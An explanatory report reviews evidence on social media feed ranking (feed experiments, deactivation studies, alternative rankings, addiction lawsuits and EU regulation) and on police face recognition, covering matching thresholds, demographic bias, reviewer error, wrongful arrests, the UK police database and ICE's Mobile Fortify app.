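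Critics have disputed how far the feed experiment's results apply outside the period it studied. After the election, Meta made emergency changes to its ranking to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi and colleagues argued that these changes reduced misinformation in the ranked feeds used for comparison. Readers could therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does. Because users were randomly assigned, the comparison still holds for the feeds Meta ran in those months. But the objection makes the results, including the finding of no effect on attitudes, weaker evidence about Facebook's ranking in normal times.

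Turning the ranking off may also be the wrong test, because any accounts the ranked feed led someone to follow will keep filling the feed after the ranking stops. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, therefore tested turning the ranking on as well as off. In the summer of 2023 they paid active US users of X to use either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, roughly three-quarters had used the ranked feed beforehand.

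| | Turning the ranking on | Turning the ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| People in the comparison | 1,206 | 3,759 |
| Engagement with X | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD, not statistically significant |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 SD | No significant change |
| Polarisation and party loyalty | No significant change | No significant change |
| Well-being | No significant change | No significant change |

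Among people who had used the chronological feed before, 25 percent of those who switched to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who did not switch. Those who switched also became more likely to follow conservative political activists, and were still following them at the end of the experiment. Even their chronological feeds contained about 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. This helps explain why turning the ranking off changed nothing, and may be one reason for the null result on Facebook.

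However, people had chosen their original setting themselves, so the two groups may have reacted differently for reasons the researchers could not observe. The results also describe X in 2023, before the company introduced the ranking model whose code it released in 2026.

The result on well-being matters more to whether users are better off than the move towards conservative opinions, which is not in itself a harm or a benefit. People used the ranked feed more, but it had no detectable effect on their life satisfaction over seven weeks. The experiment on X therefore gives little support to the claim that ranking makes adults unhappy or to the claim that the extra engagement reflects a better life.

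### What people would pay, and what happens when they stop

Economists usually measure the benefit of a free service by asking how much people would have to be paid to give it up. By this standard, social media is valuable. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019), Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers found that in 2016 the median Facebook user in the United States wanted about $48 to stop using the site for a month.

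People who do stop tend to feel slightly better, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The median user asked for about $100 to do this. Those who left freed up roughly an hour a day and reported slightly higher well-being (0.09 SD). Their political views became less polarised, but they also knew less about current news. Weeks after the payments ended, they were still using Facebook over 20 percent less than the comparison group.

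A later, much larger experiment by Allcott and colleagues found smaller gains. People who left Facebook for six weeks before the 2020 election scored 0.06 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for only one week. For Instagram, the difference was 0.04 standard deviations.

There are at least two ways to reconcile these gains with the $100. Perhaps people overestimate how much they would miss Facebook, or use it partly out of habit. Or perhaps questions about mood miss things that people reasonably value, such as hearing about a cousin's wedding or knowing what is in the news. The lasting drop in use favours the first explanation, since people who had tried life without Facebook chose to use it less. But the loss of news knowledge is a real harm, and a happiness index could easily fail to measure it.

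Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested the role of self-control more directly in *Digital Addiction* (2022), an experiment with about 2,000 Americans. Some participants received a bonus for using social media less, and they continued to use it less after the bonus ended, as one would expect of a habit. Others received a tool for limiting their own future use, which someone with perfect self-control wouldn't need, and they cut their use by about 16 percent. The researchers estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use. In the very moreish feed above, the user would rather have skipped 4 of the 14 items, or 29 percent. The two models differ, so the similarity is a coincidence, but it suggests that the invented example is plausible.

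Having friends on a platform can also keep people there even if they don't benefit from it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to leave a platform for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They also asked how the students would value having the other students at their university leave with them.

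| | Average payment needed to leave alone | Average amount users would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | $59 | $28 |
| Instagram | $47 | $10 |

The usual measure would value TikTok at $59 for each of these users, yet on average they would have paid to be rid of it for a month. The two results differ because someone who leaves alone misses what everyone else is talking about. This fills the gap in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, since a person can sensibly choose to use a platform and still be worse off because it exists. But college students are unusually connected, and an older user who follows a gardening channel probably feels much less of this pressure.

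All of these studies measure the value of a whole platform, including messages, friends' photos and event invitations, so none of them isolates the effect of ranking. Someone who misses Facebook may miss a neighbourhood group that would work just as well in chronological order. A version of TikTok that stops after 20 minutes might leave some people just as happy as quitting it does.

The best argument for ranking itself is probably that it helps users discover things. A chronological feed shows little from accounts that a user doesn't already follow, apart from reposts. In the experiment on X, the ranked feed contained more entertainment than the chronological one (52 percent of posts compared with 42 percent) and much less from news organisations (11 percent compared with 27 percent). Users also kept following some of the accounts they had found through the ranked feed. On Netflix, recent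 improvements to the recommender led people to play more distinct titles and give slightly more thumbs-up ratings. These gains are modest, but they come from people's own choices and ratings.

### Ranking for something other than engagement

If engagement is a poor proxy, a company could rank by something closer to what users want. YouTube has long used viewer surveys for this purpose, according to *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024). But few people answer surveys or press a "not interested" button, while a platform records every second of watching. Milli and colleagues say that engagement remains the main target because such feedback is scarce.

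Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences by picking, from the roughly 20 tweets in each participant's survey, the ten that the person most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's own selection, and readers felt happier. But the drop in partisan content came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties between tweets a reader wanted equally by choosing the less hostile one, the feed became much less hostile without shutting out the other side. Half of the 20 tweets had already been selected by Twitter for engagement, so a platform choosing from a larger pool could probably do better.

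Another idea is bridging-based ranking, which promotes posts that people on opposing sides value. X and Polis, a tool for online public discussion, have used versions of it with mixed success. *Re-Ranking News Comments* tested a related approach. It moved up comments that software had classified as constructive or curious, and readers saw the discussion as more respectful, trustworthy and interesting.

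Researchers can now test such ideas on live platforms without the company's help. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) describes a browser extension, installed by participants, that intercepts the feed as it loads, sends the posts to the researchers' own ranking model and displays them in the new order. Piccardi and colleagues used this method on X for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign, with about 1,250 participants. Their software identified posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. Moving these posts down the feed improved people's feelings about the other party by about 2 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100, and moving them up worsened those feelings by a similar amount.

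This result is better evidence than the null result on Facebook on whether ranking can affect attitudes at all. Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of their effects may cancel out, while Piccardi and colleagues changed only the position of hostile posts. Their result is less informative about how existing rankings affect people, because no company had chosen either of the two feeds they compared.

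The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which Stray and colleagues organised, lasted much longer, from September 2024 to February 2025. It changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of people who used those sites on a desktop computer. The researchers randomly assigned the 9,386 people in the final sample to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. A panel of expert judges helped choose three of the alternatives from outside entries, and the organisers added two of their own.

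| Alternative ranking | What it did | Significant drop in polarisation on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | No |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and outrage | Yes |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict party stereotypes | No |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats | No |
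| Add News | Inserted news on the user's topics from 95 credible sources of varied politics | Yes |

Taken together, the alternative rankings narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees out of 100. That gap has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth. On the researchers' full index of polarisation, however, the effect was only 0.03 standard deviations. Daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rose by 19 seconds on X. Changes this small suggest that a company could adopt such a ranking without losing much business.

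Users did not clearly benefit, though. They reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and the researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or empathy for the other side. Any gain went mainly to society, through marginally less hostility between parties, so a company that cared only about its users' enjoyment would have little reason to switch.

The measured effects may be too low because the extension could not change the feeds on people's phones and writers had no reason to adapt their posts to a ranking that so few people saw. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopts such a ranking itself, but this is untested. There are also reasons for caution. Only 3,739 of the more than 17,000 people who installed the extension answered the last survey, although the researchers found no significant differences between those who dropped out and those who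 stayed. About 62 percent of the sample leaned Democratic. The result for polarisation, one of ten main outcomes, only just met the usual standard of statistical significance.

### What courts and regulators have decided

On March 25, 2026, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a 20-year-old Californian named Kaley. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026). She blamed features such as recommendation algorithms, autoplay and constant notifications for her depression, suicidal thoughts and distorted view of her body. According to Duffy's *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* (2026), the jury decided that the companies had been negligent in designing their platforms, had known the design was dangerous and had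 failed to warn of the risks. It assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

The damages were $6 million, a trivial sum for Meta, whose 2025 revenue was about $201 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How the landmark verdict against Meta and YouTube could hit their businesses* (2026). But Kaley's was the first of more than 1,500 similar cases to reach trial, and hundreds of school districts and state attorneys general have also sued. A judge has since refused to overturn the verdict, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). A separate $375 million verdict against Meta in New Mexico concerned its failure to protect children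 from sexual predators, so it has little bearing on how feeds rank posts.

The Los Angeles verdict determines who must pay one woman, Kaley, unless an appeals court reverses it. A civil jury decides whether a defendant's conduct more likely than not contributed to one person's injuries, not how the average user fares. This jury considered a collection of features together, so the verdict doesn't show how Kaley would have fared with a chronological feed that still had autoplay and beauty filters. Meta says teenage mental health is too complex to blame on a single app, and YouTube says it is a streaming platform, not a social media site.

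The feed experiments don't show that the companies' feeds are harmless either, because they provide little evidence about children. Milli et al. and Stray et al. recruited only adults, and the average participant in the experiment on X was about 50 years old. Finding no effect on the well-being of 50-year-olds over seven weeks reveals almost nothing about how Instagram affects a child who starts using it at nine and continues for a decade. Ethics committees are unlikely to approve experiments that assign children to such exposure, so evidence about them will have to come mostly from weaker methods.

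The European Union's case rests on its Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create and take effective steps against them. The European Commission, which enforces the law against these platforms, can therefore find a breach when a company has ignored a risk, without proving that the service injured any particular person. The law's reach is still uncertain, partly because "addictive design" has no precise definition (Isola, 2026, *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*).

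In February 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok's design breached the law, partly because its endless scroll can put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram. It considered Meta's reminders to take a break too easy to dismiss and its parental controls too demanding for many parents (Duffy, 2026, *Facebook and Instagram’s ‘addictive design’ may violate European law, EU Commission finds*). Meta disagrees and points to its teen accounts, which let parents limit use to 15 minutes a day. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine each company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, which for Meta could exceed $12 billion.

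On November 6 the Commission issued further preliminary findings, this time on ranking itself, accusing TikTok of drawing people into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation and body image through its For You feed. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials described this as the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major platform's engagement-based recommender. According to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations*, the Commission found that the feed gave more weight to viewing time than to users' requests to see less of something. The Commission's suggested changes include giving such requests more weight and no longer using viewing time to choose videos. TikTok rejects these findings too, and told Reuters that it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see.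 It can contest the evidence before the Commission makes a final decision.

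## Identifying a face from a photograph: algorithms, human examiners and wrongful arrests

Researchers can compare software with people much more clearly at matching faces than at choosing posts for a feed. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, so a researcher who knows the answers can give software and people the same pairs and mark both. Software now does very well on these tests. But police forces mainly use it to search millions of faces for someone who may not be among them, and a police officer then decides what to do with the results.

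### How software compares two faces

The software first finds the face in a photograph and usually rotates and resizes it so that the eyes sit in a standard position. A neural network then turns the face into a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, much like the embeddings that Netflix uses for films. In *FaceNet* (2015), for example, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin at Google used 128 numbers for each face. They trained their network on sets of three photographs, two of one person and one of somebody else, adjusting it until the two vectors of the same person were closer together, by a fixed margin, than the vectors of different people. A trained network can also produce useful vectors for people who were not in its training photographs, which is necessary for police use.

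To compare two faces, the software calculates how similar their vectors are, commonly with the cosine similarity:

$$s(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The top of the fraction is the same calculation that recommenders use to match a user with an item, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. The similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as their directions diverge. For example, using made-up vectors of two numbers each, a suspect's face at (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.96 with a database photo at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.6 with another at (1, 0).

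The software reports a match when the similarity exceeds a threshold. In this example, a threshold of 0.9 would produce one match and a threshold of 0.5 two. No threshold gets every pair right, since two photos of one man taken ten years apart may look less alike than photos of two brothers. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches between different people but misses more genuine matches.

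The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, measured this trade-off for the algorithm British police use to search photographs of people they have arrested. Its *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes searches for 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, in a database of about 180,000 police photographs.

| Threshold | Searches that missed the right person, when that person was in the database | Searches that returned a wrong person, when the right one was absent |
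|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.70 finds about eight more people in every 100 searches. But at 0.70, a third of searches for people who aren't in the database return somebody else. Each vendor also has its own scale, so a score of 0.8 in one product may mean something quite different in another. Neither score means there is an 80 percent probability that the photos show the same person.

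### Checking one identity and searching for one

An automated passport gate compares a traveller's face with the photo in one passport, a task called verification or one-to-one matching. An impostor has to resemble the passport's owner to get through. *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* notes that human operators supervise these gates and can override them.

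A police search, known as identification or one-to-many matching, compares one photo with every image in a database. Each of those images is another chance for a false match. If $f$ is the probability that the software matches two different people, the probability of at least one false match among $N$ images is

$$P = 1 - (1-f)^N$$

The face recognition company ROC cites results from a US government test of one-to-one matching at a false match rate of one in a million. The table below applies that rate to larger and larger searches.

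| Images searched | Expected number of false matches | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 19 million, about the size of the UK police database | 19 | Almost 100% |

The formula assumes that comparisons are independent, but some faces resemble many others and a database may hold several photos of one person, so the exact percentages are only illustrative. Still, a false match rate that is excellent at a passport gate is too high for searching a national database. To keep the chance of any false match at 1 percent among 19 million images, the software would need a false match rate of about one in 1.9 billion. That would require a higher threshold, which would make the software miss more true matches.

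Police can avoid the misses by setting no threshold and asking for, say, the 50 most similar faces. Every search then returns 50 candidates, even when the person in the photo isn't in the database and all 50 are wrong.

### People and algorithms on the same pairs

The best-known comparison of people with software is *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018). It covers only one-to-one matching. The researchers gave 184 people the same 20 difficult pairs of photographs and asked them to rate each pair from −3 (confident the photographs showed different people) to +3 (confident they showed the same person). The researchers also ran four algorithms on the pairs.

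They scored everyone by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair showing the same person gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen pair showing different people, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

| Group or algorithm | Number of people | Median AUC (for algorithms, AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic facial examiners, who make detailed comparisons for investigations and courts | 57 | 0.93 |
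| Facial reviewers, who make quicker comparisons at work | 30 | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers, who have an unusual natural talent for faces | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2015 | | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2016 | | 0.76 |
| First algorithm from 2017 | | 0.85 |
| Second algorithm from 2017 | | 0.96 |

In two years, the algorithms went from the level of a typical student to slightly above that of a typical forensic examiner. Scores varied widely within every human group, so some examiners still did better than the best algorithm.

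The researchers then converted the best algorithm's scores to the same scale as the examiners' ratings and averaged them with each examiner's ratings. The median AUC rose to 1.0, a perfect result, and one examiner combined with the algorithm did better than two examiners together. This is probably because examiners and software tend to make mistakes on different pairs, so averaging corrects some of the mistakes of each.

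The test had only twenty pairs, and the conditions favoured the professionals, who had three months and could use their usual tools, while the students took it in one sitting. The ranking of the human groups is also uncertain. In a later study, *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven super-recognisers scored 97 percent on a similar test, forensic examiners 90 percent and students 82 percent. The difference between super-recognisers and examiners was not statistically significant. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that super-recognisers tended to give highly confident answers, while examiners used the whole scale and agreed with one another more. An investigator who needs to know when the expert is unsure may therefore prefer an examiner, even if the two are equally accurate.

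White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, asked Australian passport officers to compare ID photos with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14 percent of the photos that showed somebody else. In a second test they did no better than students, and the officers who did well were not the ones with the most experience or training. People get up to 20 percent of pairs wrong even when the photographs are sharp, evenly lit and taken from the front, according to *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*.

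There is good evidence that software outperforms people at comparing faces in two reasonably good photographs. It beats students, and probably most passport officers, by a wide margin. Software from 2017 beat specialists by a small margin, and developers have improved the software since.

### Good photographs, poor photographs and different faces

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, continuously tests algorithms that companies submit. NIST (2021) measures two error rates for searches. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for a person in the database that fail to find them. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for a person not in the database that return a match.

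Algorithms now rarely miss a match when the photographs are good. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported that the French company Idemia reached 99.88 percent accuracy on a gallery of 12 million police mugshots in early 2023. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it ranked first in all of NIST's mugshot tests, including the one with 12 million people, and that it had cut its errors in matching visa photos with border photos by over 40 percent since 2025. The vendor chose which results to announce, and a ranking does not show the error rate. Still, no examiner could do this work, because at ten seconds per comparison, one search of 12 million faces would take almost 17 years of full-time work.

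Faces are much harder to identify in poor photographs. William Crumpler of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, reported in *How Accurate are Facial Recognition Systems* (2020) that one leading algorithm's error rate in NIST's tests rose from 0.1 percent with good mugshots to 9.3 percent with pictures of people "in the wild", who may be in shadow or looking away. Algorithms have improved since, but a camera above a shop door still often captures a small, blurred face under a cap. The National Physical Laboratory's volunteers sat for sharp pictures with about 200 pixels between the eyes. With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, but this is little evidence of how well it would work on blurred footage.

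Error rates also differ between groups of people. For NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs. False matches in one-to-one comparisons were often 10 to 100 times more frequent for some groups than for others. They were generally most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for people from Eastern Europe. In searches of US mugshots, Black women had the highest rates of false matches. Rates of missed matches differed much less between groups, usually by less than a factor of three.

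Unrepresentative training photographs are a plausible cause of these differences. A network trained on few faces from one group may place those faces too close together, so that more pairs of strangers exceed the match threshold. Several algorithms developed in China had no elevated false match rate for East Asian faces, as this explanation predicts. Some of the most accurate search algorithms in 2019 had no detectable difference in false matches between groups, and the top-ranked algorithms now have very small differences, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. However, a police force may use a much older program than the one at the top of NIST's list.

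### What happens when a person checks the list

Police forces usually describe human review as the safeguard against false matches. It resembles the successful combination that Phillips and colleagues tested, but their examiners never saw the algorithm's score, so each gave an independent opinion. An officer who reviews a candidate list sees only faces that the software has selected because they look like the suspect.

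This makes the task unusually difficult. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White and colleagues tested it with real passport photographs and candidate lists from commercial software. Untrained participants made errors on more than half of the lists, and passport officers who checked an average of 60 such lists a day did no better. The researchers concluded that, in conditions like these, the accuracy of the whole system can be estimated by halving the software's benchmark score, so a system using a program that scores 99 percent would be right in about half of its cases.

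Specialist examiners in the same research did about 20 percentage points better. *Diverse types of expertise* reports similar results from a different list test, in which super-recognisers scored 76 percent, examiners 69 percent and students 46 percent. Choosing reviewers carefully may therefore help more than giving every officer an extra day of training.

Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when one's own judgement or other evidence contradicts it. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* describes experiments in which people judged pairs of faces already labelled, for example as a "match". They made more mistakes when the label was wrong than when there was no label.

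*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* comes closer to police work. Participants compared a perpetrator's face with three candidates. In one task, the researchers gave each candidate a random similarity score, and participants thought the candidates with high scores looked more like the perpetrator. In another, randomly assigned information about a candidate's criminal past had the same effect. None of the candidates was the perpetrator, but 74 percent of participants picked one in the first task and 57 percent in the second. Participants in these simulations lacked the time and further evidence that a detective has, but the researchers give reasons to think the bias is larger in real investigations.

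A police force could reduce this problem by hiding the scores and shuffling the candidates, or by asking a second reviewer to judge the pair without knowing that software had selected it.

### From a restaurant camera to a night in jail

The case of Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, shows how the steps fit together. Much of this account is allegation, because it comes mainly from *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), a statement by the ACLU, the civil liberties group representing him in his lawsuit.

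The police were looking for a man who had tried to lure a 12-year-old girl at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. An employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran grainy surveillance pictures through a statewide face recognition system, which returned Dillon as a possible match. Biometric Update's *Florida man’s facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* reports that the system rated the match at 93 percent. This number measures how similar two images are on the software's own scale, not the probability that Dillon was the man in the pictures. That probability also depended on whether the real suspect was in the database.

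Jacksonville Beach police then put Dillon's photo in a line-up, and a restaurant employee picked it out. This did not independently confirm the software's match, though it probably seemed to. The software had selected Dillon because he resembled the man on camera, while the other photos were random fillers, so even a witness with an excellent memory would be likely to choose him.

The police used the match and the witness's choice to obtain a warrant. According to the lawsuit, they did not tell the court that a McDonald's employee had described the suspect as a "regular". Dillon lived more than 300 miles away and had told police that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. A search of number-plate readers had not found his car near the restaurant around the time of the crime.

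Police arrested him in August 2024, nine months after the incident. He spent a night in jail, borrowed money and pledged the title to his truck to pay for his release. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, but his mugshot is still online.

The software found similar faces, roughly as its designers intended. The police decided to make arrests based on those resemblances, and defenders of the technology can fairly blame them. But the people affected encounter the software and the police together. Better software would produce fewer false leads, but it can't find a suspect who isn't in the database, and a larger database contains closer lookalikes for anyone missing from it.

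### The known wrongful arrests

At least 16 people in the United States have been wrongly arrested after a false match, according to Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research centre on policing. This latest count appears in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* (September 2026), a news article that draws on reporting by Fox News. The ACLU had counted 15 in June. Yu and Wessler's earlier ACLU article, *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, lists 14, beginning with Nijeer Parks in New Jersey in 2019.

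Most of the people in the known cases are Black, in line with the higher false match rates that NIST found, although Dillon is white. A misleading line-up contributed to at least seven of the arrests. In several cases, police also overlooked obvious physical differences. Michael Oliver had tattoos covering his arms, Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. Automation bias would explain these oversights, but so would haste or a lack of interest in investigating further.

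Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A member of an email list for investigators had run the suspect's picture through face recognition software and sent back her name. Detectives compared the photos themselves and thought the two women looked alike.

Angela Lipps of Tennessee was in custody from July to December 2025 over bank thefts in North Dakota. Police in Fargo and West Fargo had the same match from the company Clearview AI. West Fargo police declined to seek charges because no other evidence supported the match, while Fargo police obtained a warrant, according to her lawsuit. Fargo officials have acknowledged investigative errors.

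A written rule against relying on matches is evidently not enough. Right on Crime's *When technology gets it wrong* reports that under Orlando police policy, a match is only an investigative lead, not grounds for arrest. Orlando police still arrested Beau Burgess in 2025 after a match and a line-up. Detroit has had a stricter rule since it settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its police wrongly arrested in 2020. Its officers may no longer request a warrant based only on a match and a line-up. Indiana has a similar law.

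The true number is probably higher than 16, because suspects often don't learn that software produced their name, and the ACLU's Nathan Freed Wessler says that some police deliberately keep no record of it. Even with a complete count, calculating an error rate would require knowing how many searches police ran and how many led to correct arrests.

Face recognition also needs to be compared with human identification. Police misidentified people long before they had the software. According to the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted prisoners, mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to about 69 percent of the US convictions that DNA evidence later overturned. Face recognition might reduce such mistakes by pointing police to the right person, or add to them by giving witnesses a convincing lookalike to choose. Nobody has compared similar investigations with and without it well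 enough to tell.

### The UK's police database

UK police can search about 19 million photographs of people in custody through the Police National Database, and they make about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). These searches identify people after a crime, unlike the live street cameras that scan every passer-by. A trained operator reviews the candidates, an investigating officer checks any match, and the rules require other evidence before police act.

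The National Physical Laboratory's results for this system depend heavily on ethnicity and sex once police apply a threshold. The first column uses a threshold of 0.9 and the second uses 0.8.

| Volunteers | Right person found, when present | Wrong person returned, when absent |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 96.9% | 3.0% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 5.3% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 0.4% |
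| White women | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| White men | 90.5% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.8, a search for a Black woman who wasn't in the database returned a wrong person about 100 times as often as a search for a white woman. Black men had very few false matches but the highest rate of misses at 0.9. There were only 60 Black women and 51 Black men, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain the large gaps in false matches.

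A false match directly harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect and usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the crime-scene photo. The laboratory also estimated the demographics of these wrongly matched people if searches reflected the population that police arrest. At a threshold of 0.7, Asian men would be 27 percent of the wrong top candidates, compared with about 7 percent of arrests in the laboratory's figures. Black women would be 9 percent of wrong candidates, compared with 1 percent of arrests, and white men would be 29 percent, compared with 69 percent of arrests.

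The test database was about a hundredth the size of the real one, so false matches should be more frequent in practice at any given threshold. If the comparisons were independent, a rate of 0.2 percent at a threshold of 0.85 would become almost 20 percent with 19 million images. The real increase is probably smaller, because false matches tend to concentrate on certain faces.

The Home Office replied that, at the setting police use, the algorithm finds the right person in over 99 percent of searches for people in the database. It accepted that "in a limited set of circumstances" the algorithm is more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results, but argued that human review protects the public. It has bought a new algorithm, which it says police can use at settings without significant differences between groups. The old one, made by the German company Cognitec, dates from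 2020. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that Cognitec has updated its product several times since.

Human review offers little reassurance, because reviewers of candidate lists often make mistakes. Police already knew about the bias in 2024. They raised the match threshold that year, which reduced both false and correct matches, but lowered it again in November after officers complained, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces had complained of getting fewer potential suspects. The data protection regulator learned of the bias only shortly before the Home Office published the results in December 2025, according to the ICO's *Statement on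 the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

The police may have had a defensible reason for this choice. A lower threshold finds offenders whom detectives might otherwise miss, and detectives can discard the wrong candidates. However, the harms and benefits fall on different people, and Black and Asian people in the database bear a larger share of the risk.

Judging whether the choice was worth it requires knowing how many crimes the extra matches solved and how many innocent people they brought under investigation. The police inspectorate examined these searches in 2026 but could find out neither. Forces "couldn't clearly show performance improvements" from the technology, and inspectors could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. Some investigators didn't know that a match is not evidence. Only two forces in England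 and Wales had audited exactly the required number of searches, while 22 had sent incomplete figures or none, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*.

In its summary, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, HMICFRS also describes the technology as a valuable way to identify suspects, missing people and the dead, and notes that it reduces the need to publish suspects' pictures in the media. Wrongful arrests have occurred in Britain too. The campaign group Big Brother Watch cites the case of Alvi Choudhury, whom police held for nine hours. In November 2026 the Home Office proposed an independent watchdog and mandatory bias tests, as IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* reported.

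### Mobile Fortify

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses face recognition with fewer safeguards than these. Its agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to scan people's faces in the street and find out who they are and whether they are allowed to be in the country. Leaked emails revealed the app's existence in June 2025. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that it draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, and that agents have used it on protesters as well as on suspected undocumented immigrants.

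At a false match rate of one in a million, a search of 1.2 billion images would produce about 1,200 false matches. This shows how accurate the software would have to be, working from pictures that an agent takes by hand, sometimes of an unwilling person. It isn't an estimate of the app's real performance, because a good search algorithm would use a far stricter threshold and many of the images show the same people.

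The best-documented error comes from testimony by an official of Customs and Border Protection, ICE's sister agency. According to 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*, agents scanned a woman's face during an immigration raid and the app returned two different names, both wrong. One case can't establish how often the app fails, but it does contradict ICE's position that a result is a "definitive" determination of someone's immigration status. A British officer or a detective in Orlando is at least supposed to treat a match as a lead, a formal protection that ICE's position removes.

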